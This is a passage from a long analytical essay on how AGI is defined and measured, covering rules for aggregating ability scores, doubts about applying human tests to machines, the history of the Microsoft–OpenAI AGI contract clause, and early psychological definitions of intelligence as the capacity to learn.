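Perfect storage would raise GPT-5's score to 67. A system that was perfect at everything else but couldn't store anything would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to warn that the total can mislead, since such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. The system wouldn't be AGI by their definition, which requires a score of 100. But the total can mislead when people use it to say how close a system is to AGI, or when they lower the threshold. A model that scored above 95 per cent, the mark in Khoja's forecast, could still lack almost half of the storage points.

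The geometric mean is much harsher. It multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

A single zero makes the product zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0, although GPT-5 is clearly more capable. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. If GPT-5 scored 1 per cent on storage, its total would jump from 0 to 39 per cent. Raising storage from 1 to 100 per cent would then increase the total only to 61 per cent.

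Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something in between. Both means belong to one family:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent, down from 27 and 58 (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one percentage point higher than the current one).

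The formula fails when p is negative and a score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, but the true value is 0, and a floor a thousand times smaller would have produced 8. The average over the whole range of p depends much less on the floor. Without it, the average would fall from 24 per cent to about 22.

Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent on storage and is otherwise the same. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while the coherence-based measure would rise from 24 to roughly 55. Fourati supports the stricter measure by noting that its score of 24 is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored between 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because those results depend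 on how hard the puzzles are, and scores on an easier set could have matched the arithmetic mean just as well.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights instead. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing lacks something "constitutive" of general intelligence, so abilities should count in proportion to how central they are. The proposed weights combine how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in tests on people and a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. The resulting figures, which Reynolds calls illustrative, are 14 per cent for reasoning, 13 each for knowledge and mathematics, 12 each for working memory and literacy, 8 each for vision and hearing, 7 each for storage and retrieval, and 6 for speed.

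The proposal starts from the objection that equal weights undervalue storage, but it lowers storage's weight from 10 per cent to 7. With these weights, GPT-5's total rises to about 64 per cent. The human data are probably the reason for the lower weight. Nearly everyone in those samples could form new memories, so the statistics show how differences in that ability correlate with differences in others, but provide very little evidence about what happens to a mind that lacks it entirely.

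Reynolds assesses learning separately. An assessor teaches the system some new items, tests it at once, and tests it again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without tools. The durable learning index is the average share of the first score that the system keeps in the later tests. If a system scores 80 per cent on the first day and 40 per cent a week later, it has retained half. To earn the label "general-purpose" in Reynolds's illustrative scheme, a system would have to pass a threshold on this index as well as on the weighted total, so a perfect score in mathematics couldn't make up for poor retention. But the index doesn't measure how efficiently a system learns. A system that needed a thousand lessons to reach 80 per cent would get the same result as one that needed a single lesson, if both remembered equally well.

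The next table shows each rule applied to the published scores and to an imaginary system that is perfect at nine abilities but has no storage.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Perfect except for storage | Can strengths make up for a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, arithmetic mean | 27 | 57 | 90 | Yes, point for point |
| Reynolds's weights | 30 | 64 | 93 | Yes, but a point in reasoning is worth two in storage |
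| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 | about 38 | Partly, and less as the weakness gets worse |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | Partly, but never for a zero |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

The harsher rules depend heavily on how the abilities are divided. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept storage and retrieval together, as McGrew's list does, GPT-5 would have scored 20 per cent on the combined ability, and its geometric mean over nine abilities would have been about 54 per cent instead of 0. The arithmetic mean would have risen only from 57 to 61 per cent. Dividing the abilities more finely lowers the scores. When Fourati takes geometric means within the abilities, GPT-5's reasoning falls from 70 per cent to 19 or 5, depending on the weights, and its hearing falls from 60 to nearly 0. Fourati concludes that even 24 per cent is too generous. One could equally conclude that a rule is a poor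 measure of intelligence if splitting one category can change its result from 54 to 0.

Whether to average the scores or set a minimum for each ability depends on what the system has to do. An average describes a model's usefulness fairly well for someone who asks one-off questions, because they lose little from its lack of memory storage. But on a two-week software repair, skill at calculus can't make up for forgetting everything overnight. "General" is supposed to cover both kinds of task, so a system that scores zero for storage lacks part of what the word requires. This is a reason to set a minimum for each ability and to be wary of any single total.

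### Whether a test for people works on a machine

All of these calculations assume that a score means the same thing for a machine as it does for a person, which may not be true. A psychologist who asks someone to define forty words, for example, is mainly using them to estimate broader abilities. People learn most of their vocabulary by meeting words in use and working out what they mean, so someone who knows many rare words has probably been good at learning and reasoning. A disk can store definitions of all forty words without being able to learn or reason.

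*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes the general objection that psychologists calibrate their tests on a defined human population, and outside that population a test may no longer measure what it was meant to. The paper compares giving such a test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) gives the example of a personality questionnaire, where reversing the order of the questions, which people would barely notice, can substantially change a model's answers. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a comparison in which models' rankings on human psychological tests did not predict their rankings on related practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. These examples give reason to be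 suspicious of using human tests on machines, but they mostly concern attitudes and personality, so they do not show that the ability tests of Hendrycks and colleagues fail.

An older version of the objection applies to benchmarks in general. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. On this view, a model's high score in mathematics might reflect its training more than its ability to handle anything new.

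GPT-5's profile supports the objection. It has nine points out of ten for knowledge and none for storage, a combination one would expect in a person only after an illness or injury. An adult who knows that much history and chemistry learned it with the same memory that the storage tests examine, so in people a large store of knowledge is good evidence of an ability to learn. That inference fails for GPT-5, the kind of system the definition is meant to assess, because it acquired its knowledge in training, which then stopped. However, the profile reveals this problem because it includes a separate score for storage, whereas a single IQ score could have hidden it.

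Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial reply. They regard passing a dataset as usually necessary but not sufficient for mastering the task, and they want assessors to try reworded and similar questions. They also test narrow abilities, so that a system can't easily use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. These precautions deal well with memorised answers, but they don't establish that a model which passes fresh questions on deduction will also do the other things we would expect of a person who passed them.

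A machine can also fail a human test because it lacks an ability that the test isn't meant to measure. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns, when given the problems as images. When given the same problems as text, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people. In another experiment, enlarging some puzzles without changing their logic made models do much worse. GPT-5 may therefore have lost some of its points for induction because of poor vision.

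A deeper doubt about the division into ten abilities is that it rests on which scores correlate in people. Krakauer found that a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in 19 AI models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical human data. In a related analysis of the newest models, the share was only 64 per cent, but the analysis covered just four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. The 90 per cent figure is probably too high as well, because companies build each model to beat earlier ones at everything. A larger study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, put the share at about 66 per cent. They preferred to call what they had found "achievement" rather than intelligence. None of these results shows that a model's abilities divide in the way CHC divides human abilities.

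The definition's list of human abilities is a sensible checklist of what a machine must be able to do to match a person, even if the machine's own strengths and weaknesses fall into different groups. The list is less reliable for diagnosing what is going on inside the machine, and Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards that use when they speak of defects in the "engine".

### Learning as a separate ability in DeepMind's framework

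Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose authors include Morris and Legg, treats learning as a separate ability. It draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology, and lists a different ten abilities: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It defines learning as acquiring new knowledge, skills or understanding "through experience, study, or instruction", and memory as storing and retrieving information over time. Under these definitions, being able to recall old facts but not update them is a failure of learning, and losing a fact after picking it up is a failure of memory.

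The framework lists six kinds of learning:

- forming concepts
- associating things that occur together
- learning from reward and punishment
- learning by watching others
- learning a skill through practice
- learning a language, including a programming language

This is considerably broader than the storage tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, and much closer to what the woman at the chess club did.

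Separating learning from memory could change the assessment of a frozen model. Such a model might learn the rules of an invented language within a conversation and do well on the learning tests, then lose marks on memory in the next conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues would record the same behaviour as a failure to learn continually. But the DeepMind researchers don't seem satisfied with temporary learning. They note that many current systems learn only during training or within their input, and that robust systems should learn *and retain* new skills over time. A frozen model's result would depend on whether the testers put a delay into the learning tests.

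The framework compares a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. It reports the percentage of them that the system outperforms on each ability, without adding up a total. People and machines should have the same tools. The DeepMind researchers conclude that a system that lags behind people on even one ability can't match the generality of human intelligence. Under this newer framework, a system that fails at learning can't pass, however good it is at the other nine abilities. The 2023 levels had left that unclear.

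Nobody can yet apply this definition to a real system with much confidence. The published profiles are hypothetical, and the researchers say one of the main sources of uncertainty is construct validity, which is whether a test isolates the ability it is meant to measure. They also say that existing benchmarks have large gaps in four areas, including learning.

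## Economic definitions and the Microsoft–OpenAI profit threshold

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For almost seven years, a version of this definition helped determine how much of OpenAI's technology Microsoft could use, so it has probably had more practical effect than any definition by a psychologist.

### What "most economically valuable work" includes

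"Highly autonomous" rules out tools that a person has to steer at every step, but OpenAI did not specify how much supervision it would allow. "Outperform humans" could mean beating the average worker in each job or the best. "Most" presumably means more than half, but it could refer to jobs, hours or wages. If a surgeon earns ten times as much as a cleaner, a machine that can replace the surgeon counts for ten cleaners by wages but only one by headcount. Raising a child at home is valuable but unpaid, so the definition seems to exclude it but include the same work done for pay in a nursery.

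Unlike the DeepMind scale and METR's definition, the Charter's definition makes no exception for physical work. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages. A system that did all of these jobs perfectly, and no others, would fall short of "most" whether measured by jobs or by wages. It might still pass half if one counted tasks instead, because jobs that can't be done from home include some tasks that can, such as writing nursing notes or drawing up schedules for a building site.

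OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI quite differently from the Charter, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A highly intelligent system with no robot body might meet this definition but not the Charter's.

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, had proposed a similar idea in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which machines have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably, so a machine doesn't have to outperform people to pass.

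Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard called high-level machine intelligence, which is reached when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Aguilera Briones reports that the median estimate in such surveys is 2047, with a 10 per cent chance by 2027. When asked about the full automation of labour, researchers gave it an even chance by 2116. That question asks about occupations instead of tasks. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Perhaps respondents thought that combining tasks into a job is a difficult task of its own, but it is at least as likely that they thought of people they knew when they read the word "occupation".

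All these definitions rely on a fraction of the following kind:

share = (work at which machines reach the standard) ÷ (all work that people are paid to do)

The Charter requires machines to do more than half of the work "better than humans". The surveys require them to do all of it "better and cheaper". Nilsson reports the share of work machines can do and sets no threshold. None of these measures depends on how a machine became able to do the work, and the Charter's definition, which uses the plural "systems", doesn't require one machine to do all of it. The bundle of ten thousand frozen programs would qualify if its tasks covered enough of the economy.

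### The difference between doing the work and being paid for it

Suppose a company builds a system that can do a bookkeeper's whole job as well as a good bookkeeper. At first the computing costs $90 an hour, and a bookkeeper costs $30. The system passes Nilsson's test for this job but fails the surveys' standard because it isn't cheaper.

Then chips improve and the cost falls to $5. The system now meets the surveys' standard too, but almost nobody buys it, because the law requires a human signature on the accounts and business owners trust the bookkeepers they have. Any measure of adoption, such as the number of jobs machines have taken over, therefore barely changes.

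A few years later the legislature drops the signature rule and most businesses switch. By then four rivals sell equally good systems, and competition has pushed the price down to $5.10. Machines keep nearly all the country's books, but their makers earn a profit of only ten cents an hour.

The machine's abilities did not change throughout this example. Technical feasibility depends mostly on the machine, while cost also depends on chips and wages. Adoption depends on all of these plus law, habit and trust, and profit depends on competition as well. As definitions move from feasibility toward profit, they become easier for an outsider to check but provide less information about the machine. To address this, the survey question asks respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

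It isn't obvious whether "outperform" in the Charter takes cost into account. An employer would say that a worker who is slightly better at three times the price has not outperformed anyone, but someone judging only the quality of the work would disagree. Aguilera Briones concludes that economic definitions can't be used to judge existing systems without evidence that machines are substituting for labour. This is right for a definition based on adoption, but too strong for the Charter's, because a trial could test whether a machine outperforms bookkeepers before any firm had bought it.

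### Mechanised farming and the changing list of jobs

Around 1800, roughly three-quarters of American workers farmed. Fewer than 2 in 100 do now, and machines do most of the work the others would have done. Defining AGI as machines that outperform people at most of the work of their day could therefore include the tractor and the combine harvester.

A tractor that needs a driver isn't "highly autonomous", but engineers can build farm machines that don't need one. A fleet of fully autonomous ploughs, seeders, harvesters and milking machines sent back to 1800 would outperform people at most of the economically valuable work of that year, even though it couldn't write a letter or mend a shoe. Read literally, the Charter's definition makes the fleet AGI in 1800, although the same fleet is plainly narrow today.

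In a hypothetical country of 100 workers, 75 farm. The fleet can do the farming and nothing else, so the share is 75 per cent. The displaced farmers then find work as teachers, mechanics and clerks until only three people still farm for a living. The share is now 3 per cent, although the machines are the same and grow just as much food.

A fixed list of jobs, such as the occupations of 2018 with their 2018 wages, avoids this collapse, but narrow machines can take over those jobs one at a time while people move to work that isn't on the list. A list updated every year has the opposite problem. When machines do something cheaply, people mostly stop getting paid to do it, so it drops off the list. The remaining work is largely what machines are still bad at, so machines could improve for a century without ever outperforming humans at most of the work on the current list.

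OpenAI did not choose between the fixed list of work and the updated one. The fixed list suits a forecast, since everyone knows in advance what would prove it right. The updated list better captures generality, because a machine could only keep outperforming people on it by doing work that didn't exist when it was trained. However, it also depends on what people do next, and they may prefer human teachers and musicians even when machines are better.

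### How well AI does paid work

Researchers have begun to test AI on work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's output with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At launch in autumn 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71 per cent for its GPT-5.2 that December and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

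The 83 per cent figure counts ties as well as wins, and it covers occupations that people mostly do at a computer. Each task comes with its instructions and files, so the figure leaves out the work of finding out what the client wants, which takes up much of a professional's day. It therefore does not show that AI outperformed people at 83 per cent of economically valuable work.

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a collaboration between the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents on whole jobs. They collected 240 paid freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost about $630. Evaluators asked whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent met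 this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

That figure describes the agents of a year ago, and newer ones have presumably done better. Within a few weeks of each other, one study found the best AI almost level with professionals and the other found it failing 39 projects out of 40. The two tests cover different fields, and some of the failures came from poor handling of video and design files, so task length doesn't fully explain the gap. But a test of whether machines outperform people at "most economically valuable work" has to use either documents or projects as the unit of work, and in late 2025 that choice could determine whether AI came close or fell far short.

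### The original AGI clause

OpenAI's definition gained legal force when the company needed money for computing. In July 2019 OpenAI announced an investment from Microsoft and said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) collected this and later versions of the wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

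The contract stayed private until lawyers produced it as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". The singular makes the test harder to meet, because a company could no longer claim that separate coding, translation and driving products together cover most work. A lawyer might still argue that putting all three behind one menu makes them a single system.

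OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that such a system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". This wording suggests that Microsoft would have kept its licences to earlier models, whereas Willison describes its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming null and void. The practical difference might have been small, since few customers would pay much for the old models once the new one existed.

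The clause suited a nonprofit that wanted to take investors' money without giving them control of its most powerful technology. In a May 2023 text message, an exhibit described in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". Microsoft, however, was spending billions of dollars on a licence that OpenAI could curtail by applying a definition with no list of jobs, no pass mark and no outside judge. Willison recalls a 2023 hypothetical by the finance columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI's board pays the investors their capped return, dismisses them and goes back to benefiting humanity.

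### The threshold of about $100 billion

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had added a financial condition for achieving AGI. Neither company had disclosed the agreement, and the report relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had built systems able to generate the maximum total profits it could owe its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That amount was about $100 billion, according to the documents.

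The wording is more specific than the headlines that reduced it to "AGI means $100 billion in profit". "Total" means profits added up over the years, rather than $100 billion in one year. "Ability to generate" refers to profits the systems could earn, even if they have not yet earned them. "Only when" makes this ability a necessary condition, but leaves room for others. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report as two requirements: the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate about $100 billion or more for early investors. On that account, the old definition still applied, and Microsoft gained a second requirement for OpenAI to meet.

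The $100 billion figure seems to have come from the returns OpenAI had promised investors rather than from a view about intelligence. OpenAI then had a "capped-profit" structure, in which investors could receive only a fixed multiple of their investment, and $100 billion was apparently the sum of those caps for the earliest investors. Once they could expect the full amount, they had nothing more to gain from profits, and ending Microsoft's licence would not reduce its promised return.

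The condition gave Microsoft long-term protection, since OpenAI was losing money when The Decoder wrote its summary and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The OpenAI board nevertheless kept sole authority to declare AGI until October 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. It is less clear who would have judged whether a system had the "ability" to earn such a sum.

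By 2025, neither company's public statements fitted a contract that treated AGI as a single event. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". A month later, according to The Decoder, OpenAI wrote that it now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". That view makes it hard to decide when a contract should stop payments. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that because the agreement was so opaque and so much money was involved, a dispute over theory was almost bound to become one over the contract.

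### An expert panel, and then no clause

The companies renegotiated before that happened. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Neither company said in the announcement who would choose the experts or what standard the panel would apply.

Microsoft would also have lost much less than before from verification. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and now included models built after AGI. Three things still depended on AGI. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified it. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to selling access to OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud service.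 In return for its other concessions, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, and was free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in Fortune, judged that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership.

The two companies had opposite interests in the panel's verdict, because OpenAI would save money if the panel declared AGI early, while Microsoft would gain from every month of delay. That was a good reason to bring in outsiders, but experts who disagree about what AGI is would only have continued the same argument. If the profit condition was still in force, the reorganisation created another problem. OpenAI was replacing capped returns with ordinary shares, whose returns have no maximum, so a threshold based on the maximum that investors could receive would have needed a new meaning. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27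 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same, but they did not say what the definition was (OpenAI, 2026).

Two months later, the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and it stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applied, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, explained that OpenAI no longer had a duty to announce AGI and that no panel remained to rule on whether it had been achieved.

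The immediate cause was commercial. OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared this would violate their contract, according to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Some reports of the change were inaccurate. Mint gave the old definition as "economically viable work", which means work that covers its costs, and said the panel would declare AGI, when it could only have confirmed OpenAI's declaration.

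| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences |
| 2023, as reported | The ability to generate about $100 billion in total profits for early investors, reportedly on top of the work test | OpenAI's board, perhaps with some check on the profit condition | Microsoft could lose rights to the new technology |
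| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI declared and an expert panel verified | Revenue share, research access and exclusivity would end |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing; payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 |

Musk's trial began in the week that the clause ended, so the public got to read the 2019 definition when it no longer applied. The court did not interpret the definition, so no court has said what "most economically valuable work" means or whether any system does it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", as The Information reported, and kept both sides from going into detail on the risks of AGI. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

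Meanwhile, OpenAI was giving AGI less prominence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed that the principles Altman published in April dealt more with present problems and less with a future AGI than the Charter had. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" and said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached, according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

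### Whether $100 billion in profit would show anything

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported net income of about $100 billion for 2024 and about $132 billion for 2025. Most of it came from advertising, much of that beside search results. Because the reported threshold was a running total, the fairer comparison is with Google's cumulative profits, which passed $100 billion in about 2016. If profit alone were enough, Google's search engine would have been an AGI by then. It was excellent at finding web pages and choosing advertisements to go with them, but it could not have done any of its users' jobs.

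This counterexample refutes the headline version of the threshold but not the version in The Decoder's summary, which also requires outperforming humans at most work. A search engine fails that requirement, and with both conditions in place, no narrow product could trigger the clause just by making money.

A general system that makes no money is a more serious problem, because it counts against any version of the definition that requires profit. In the bookkeeping example, the machine did its job perfectly, but competition removed the profits. A laboratory might also give its system away, spend every dollar on the next one, or keep it off the market because it is dangerous. In a term sheet prepared for investors in 2018, another of the trial exhibits, OpenAI stated that it might never make a profit and was free to reinvest all its cash flow in research. It also warned that it would be hard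 to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". If that warning is right, profit may be a poor sign that AGI has arrived.

The phrase "ability to generate" seems to resolve this objection, because a system that could earn $100 billion has that ability even if its owner gives it away. But accountants can only verify profits that a company has made. Estimates of what it could have made depend on guesses about prices, rivals and regulation, and each side's economists would guess differently. Counting potential profits would therefore miss fewer general systems than counting actual profits, but the parties would be back to arguing about a hypothetical.

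### What a contract needs from a definition

One can defend the profit threshold as a practical contract term rather than a theory of intelligence. Contracts often use a convenient measure in place of the thing people care about. Some crop insurance pays out when a weather station records too little rain, whether or not a particular farmer's wheat has died. The insurer accepts that it will sometimes pay a farmer with a good harvest, because rainfall costs little to check and neither side can change it. Similarly, Microsoft and OpenAI needed to know when certain rights would end, and they could settle that without defining intelligence.

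I think this defence succeeds against people who mocked the threshold as bad philosophy.

The comparison with rainfall is less helpful in defending the clause as a contract term. Rainfall works as a trigger because anyone can check it and no one can manipulate it. OpenAI could influence its own profits by spending more on research, and the "ability to generate" profits can't be measured directly.

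The other versions have different faults. The 2019 clause was easy to apply because six people could decide the matter quickly, but they governed one of the parties. The expert panel would have been more independent, but it had no published standard to apply. The April 2026 terms use dates and a cap on payments, which anyone can verify but which have nothing to do with AGI. The argument for verifiable triggers, applied consistently, leads to terms like these. It is a good argument for writing contracts this way, but it does not support citing the $100 billion figure as a measure of a machine's intelligence. Aguilera Briones similarly excludes contractual triggers from the definitions he scores, on the grounds that they stipulate a threshold instead of describing anything.

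### Where learning enters

Neither the Charter nor any reported version of the contract mentions learning. Employers care about it a great deal because they seldom hire someone for a single task. A new insurance clerk might process eight claims an hour in her first month and fourteen after a year, once she has learned which garages inflate their bills and which forms always come back. A system that steadily processes eleven an hour is faster than she is at first but slower by the end of the year, so whether it outperforms humans at this job depends on when they are compared. GDPval's tasks resemble the first day on the job, since each is self-contained and nothing the model learns on one helps with the next.

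A system that can't improve on the job may still be the better purchase if its developer retrains it. Suppose the tax rules change and retraining the bookkeeping system costs $1 million. If 100,000 businesses use it, that is $10 per business, far less than sending a bookkeeper on a course. Because the developer can copy the retrained system to every customer, a machine that learns slowly and expensively can take over any job that is much the same everywhere.

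The advantage disappears when each workplace requires different knowledge. A bakery's accounts might depend on a supplier who delivers late, a cousin who gets paid in kind and an owner who records catering orders in a separate notebook. A person learns this in a few weeks. Nobody will spend $1 million on retraining for one bakery, so the system has to learn the bakery's habits itself, rely on notes that someone keeps for it, or do the job badly. Under economic definitions, learning therefore counts as a cost, which ranges from trivial to prohibitive depending on the job.

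How much a definition requires therefore depends on how much paid work resembles the bakery example. Nilsson seems to have thought a lot of it does. Special-purpose programs could in principle pass his employment test one job at a time, but he argued against building them and recommended general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

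## Why theories of general intelligence include learning

Economic definitions treat learning as a cost, but several early psychologists defined intelligence as the ability to learn. In 1921 the Journal of Educational Psychology published *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a symposium in which leading researchers defined intelligence. Walter Dearborn's definition was "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and Herbert Woodrow's was "the capacity to acquire capacity". Stephen Colvin called a person intelligent insofar as he "has learned, or can learn, to adjust himself to his environment". V. A. C. Henmon's definition included both "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed".

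These definitions disagree about someone who has learned a great deal but can't learn any more. Suppose a brain injury leaves an experienced engineer's knowledge intact but prevents her from forming new memories. She still meets Colvin's definition, which accepts either past learning or the ability to learn, but she meets only half of Henmon's, which requires both knowledge and the capacity to acquire it. By Woodrow's definition she has lost nearly all her intelligence, even though she can still design a bridge.

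Legg and Hutter (2007), who quote most of these definitions in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult knows to avoid. They think the answer depends on how much time each gets. Someone may solve a hard problem immediately just by drawing on experience, or eventually just by trying a vast number of answers. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

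The amount of help a learner receives matters too. *On the Relation of Intelligence to Efficiency*, a 1915 article in *The Psychological Clinic*, describes two people who are equally good at adding columns of figures both before and after practice. One had the best instruction available and the other had none. The article judges the self-taught person more competent, because the other had borrowed the results of a teacher's knowledge. Chollet's measure of intelligence, a century later, has to correct for a similar advantage.

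Not everyone in the symposium mentioned learning. Lewis Terman, who had adapted the first modern intelligence test for American use, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly. He also warned against defining it solely as the ability to pass the tests on a particular scale. Two years later, Edwin Boring gave nearly that definition when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure.

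### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Raymond Cattell, the first of the three psychologists CHC theory is named after, divided intelligence into two kinds. Fluid intelligence is a general and flexible ability to deal with problems, which Cattell considered largely innate. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired. An adolescent may have about as much fluid intelligence as an adult but usually has less crystallised intelligence because they have less experience. In Cattell's account, people build crystallised intelligence by applying their fluid intelligence to whatever they study.

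The distinction explains why the child and the injured engineer can both seem intelligent. However, fluid intelligence isn't quite the ability to learn. Psychologists often measure it with puzzles such as Raven's matrices, which a person normally attempts once each without finding out whether the answers were right. Legg and Hutter call this a static test. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt and sees whether the person improves. Someone who learns very well but has had little schooling might do badly on a static test of knowledge and well on a dynamic one.

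Dynamic tests have never become standard for people, because they take a lot of the tester's time and give the tester more chances to influence the result. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could act as the tester when the subject is a machine.

### Whether people differ in how fast they learn

If intelligence is the ability to learn, people with high intelligence test scores should improve faster with practice. In his 1946 article "The Ability to Learn", Woodrow reviewed experiments in which people practised fairly simple tasks over many sessions. Their gains had little or no correlation with their intelligence scores, and people who gained a lot on one task did not reliably gain a lot on another. He concluded that the ability to improve with practice was not the same as intelligence, and that there was probably no single ability to learn.

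Gains are hard to measure, though. Someone who scores 90 out of 100 on the first day can improve by ten points at most. A gain also contains the measurement errors of two tests. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in scores on each test is noise, that scores are equally spread out on both, and that first and last scores correlate at 0.8. Half of the variation in gains is then noise. If gains and intelligence really correlated at 0.5, the measured correlation would be about 0.35, even with a perfect intelligence test. Noise would therefore weaken a real relationship without hiding it. Woodrow's result is probably sound for practice at simple tasks, but it is weaker evidence about how people learn a subject like law.

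A much larger study used schoolwork instead. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analysed 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets. The students, more than 6,000 of them according to Young (2024), were taking courses in mathematics, science or languages, from elementary school to college. They practised on computer systems that corrected them as they worked. The researchers divided each course into small skills and fitted a model of roughly this form:

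log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = s + k + (r + g) × n

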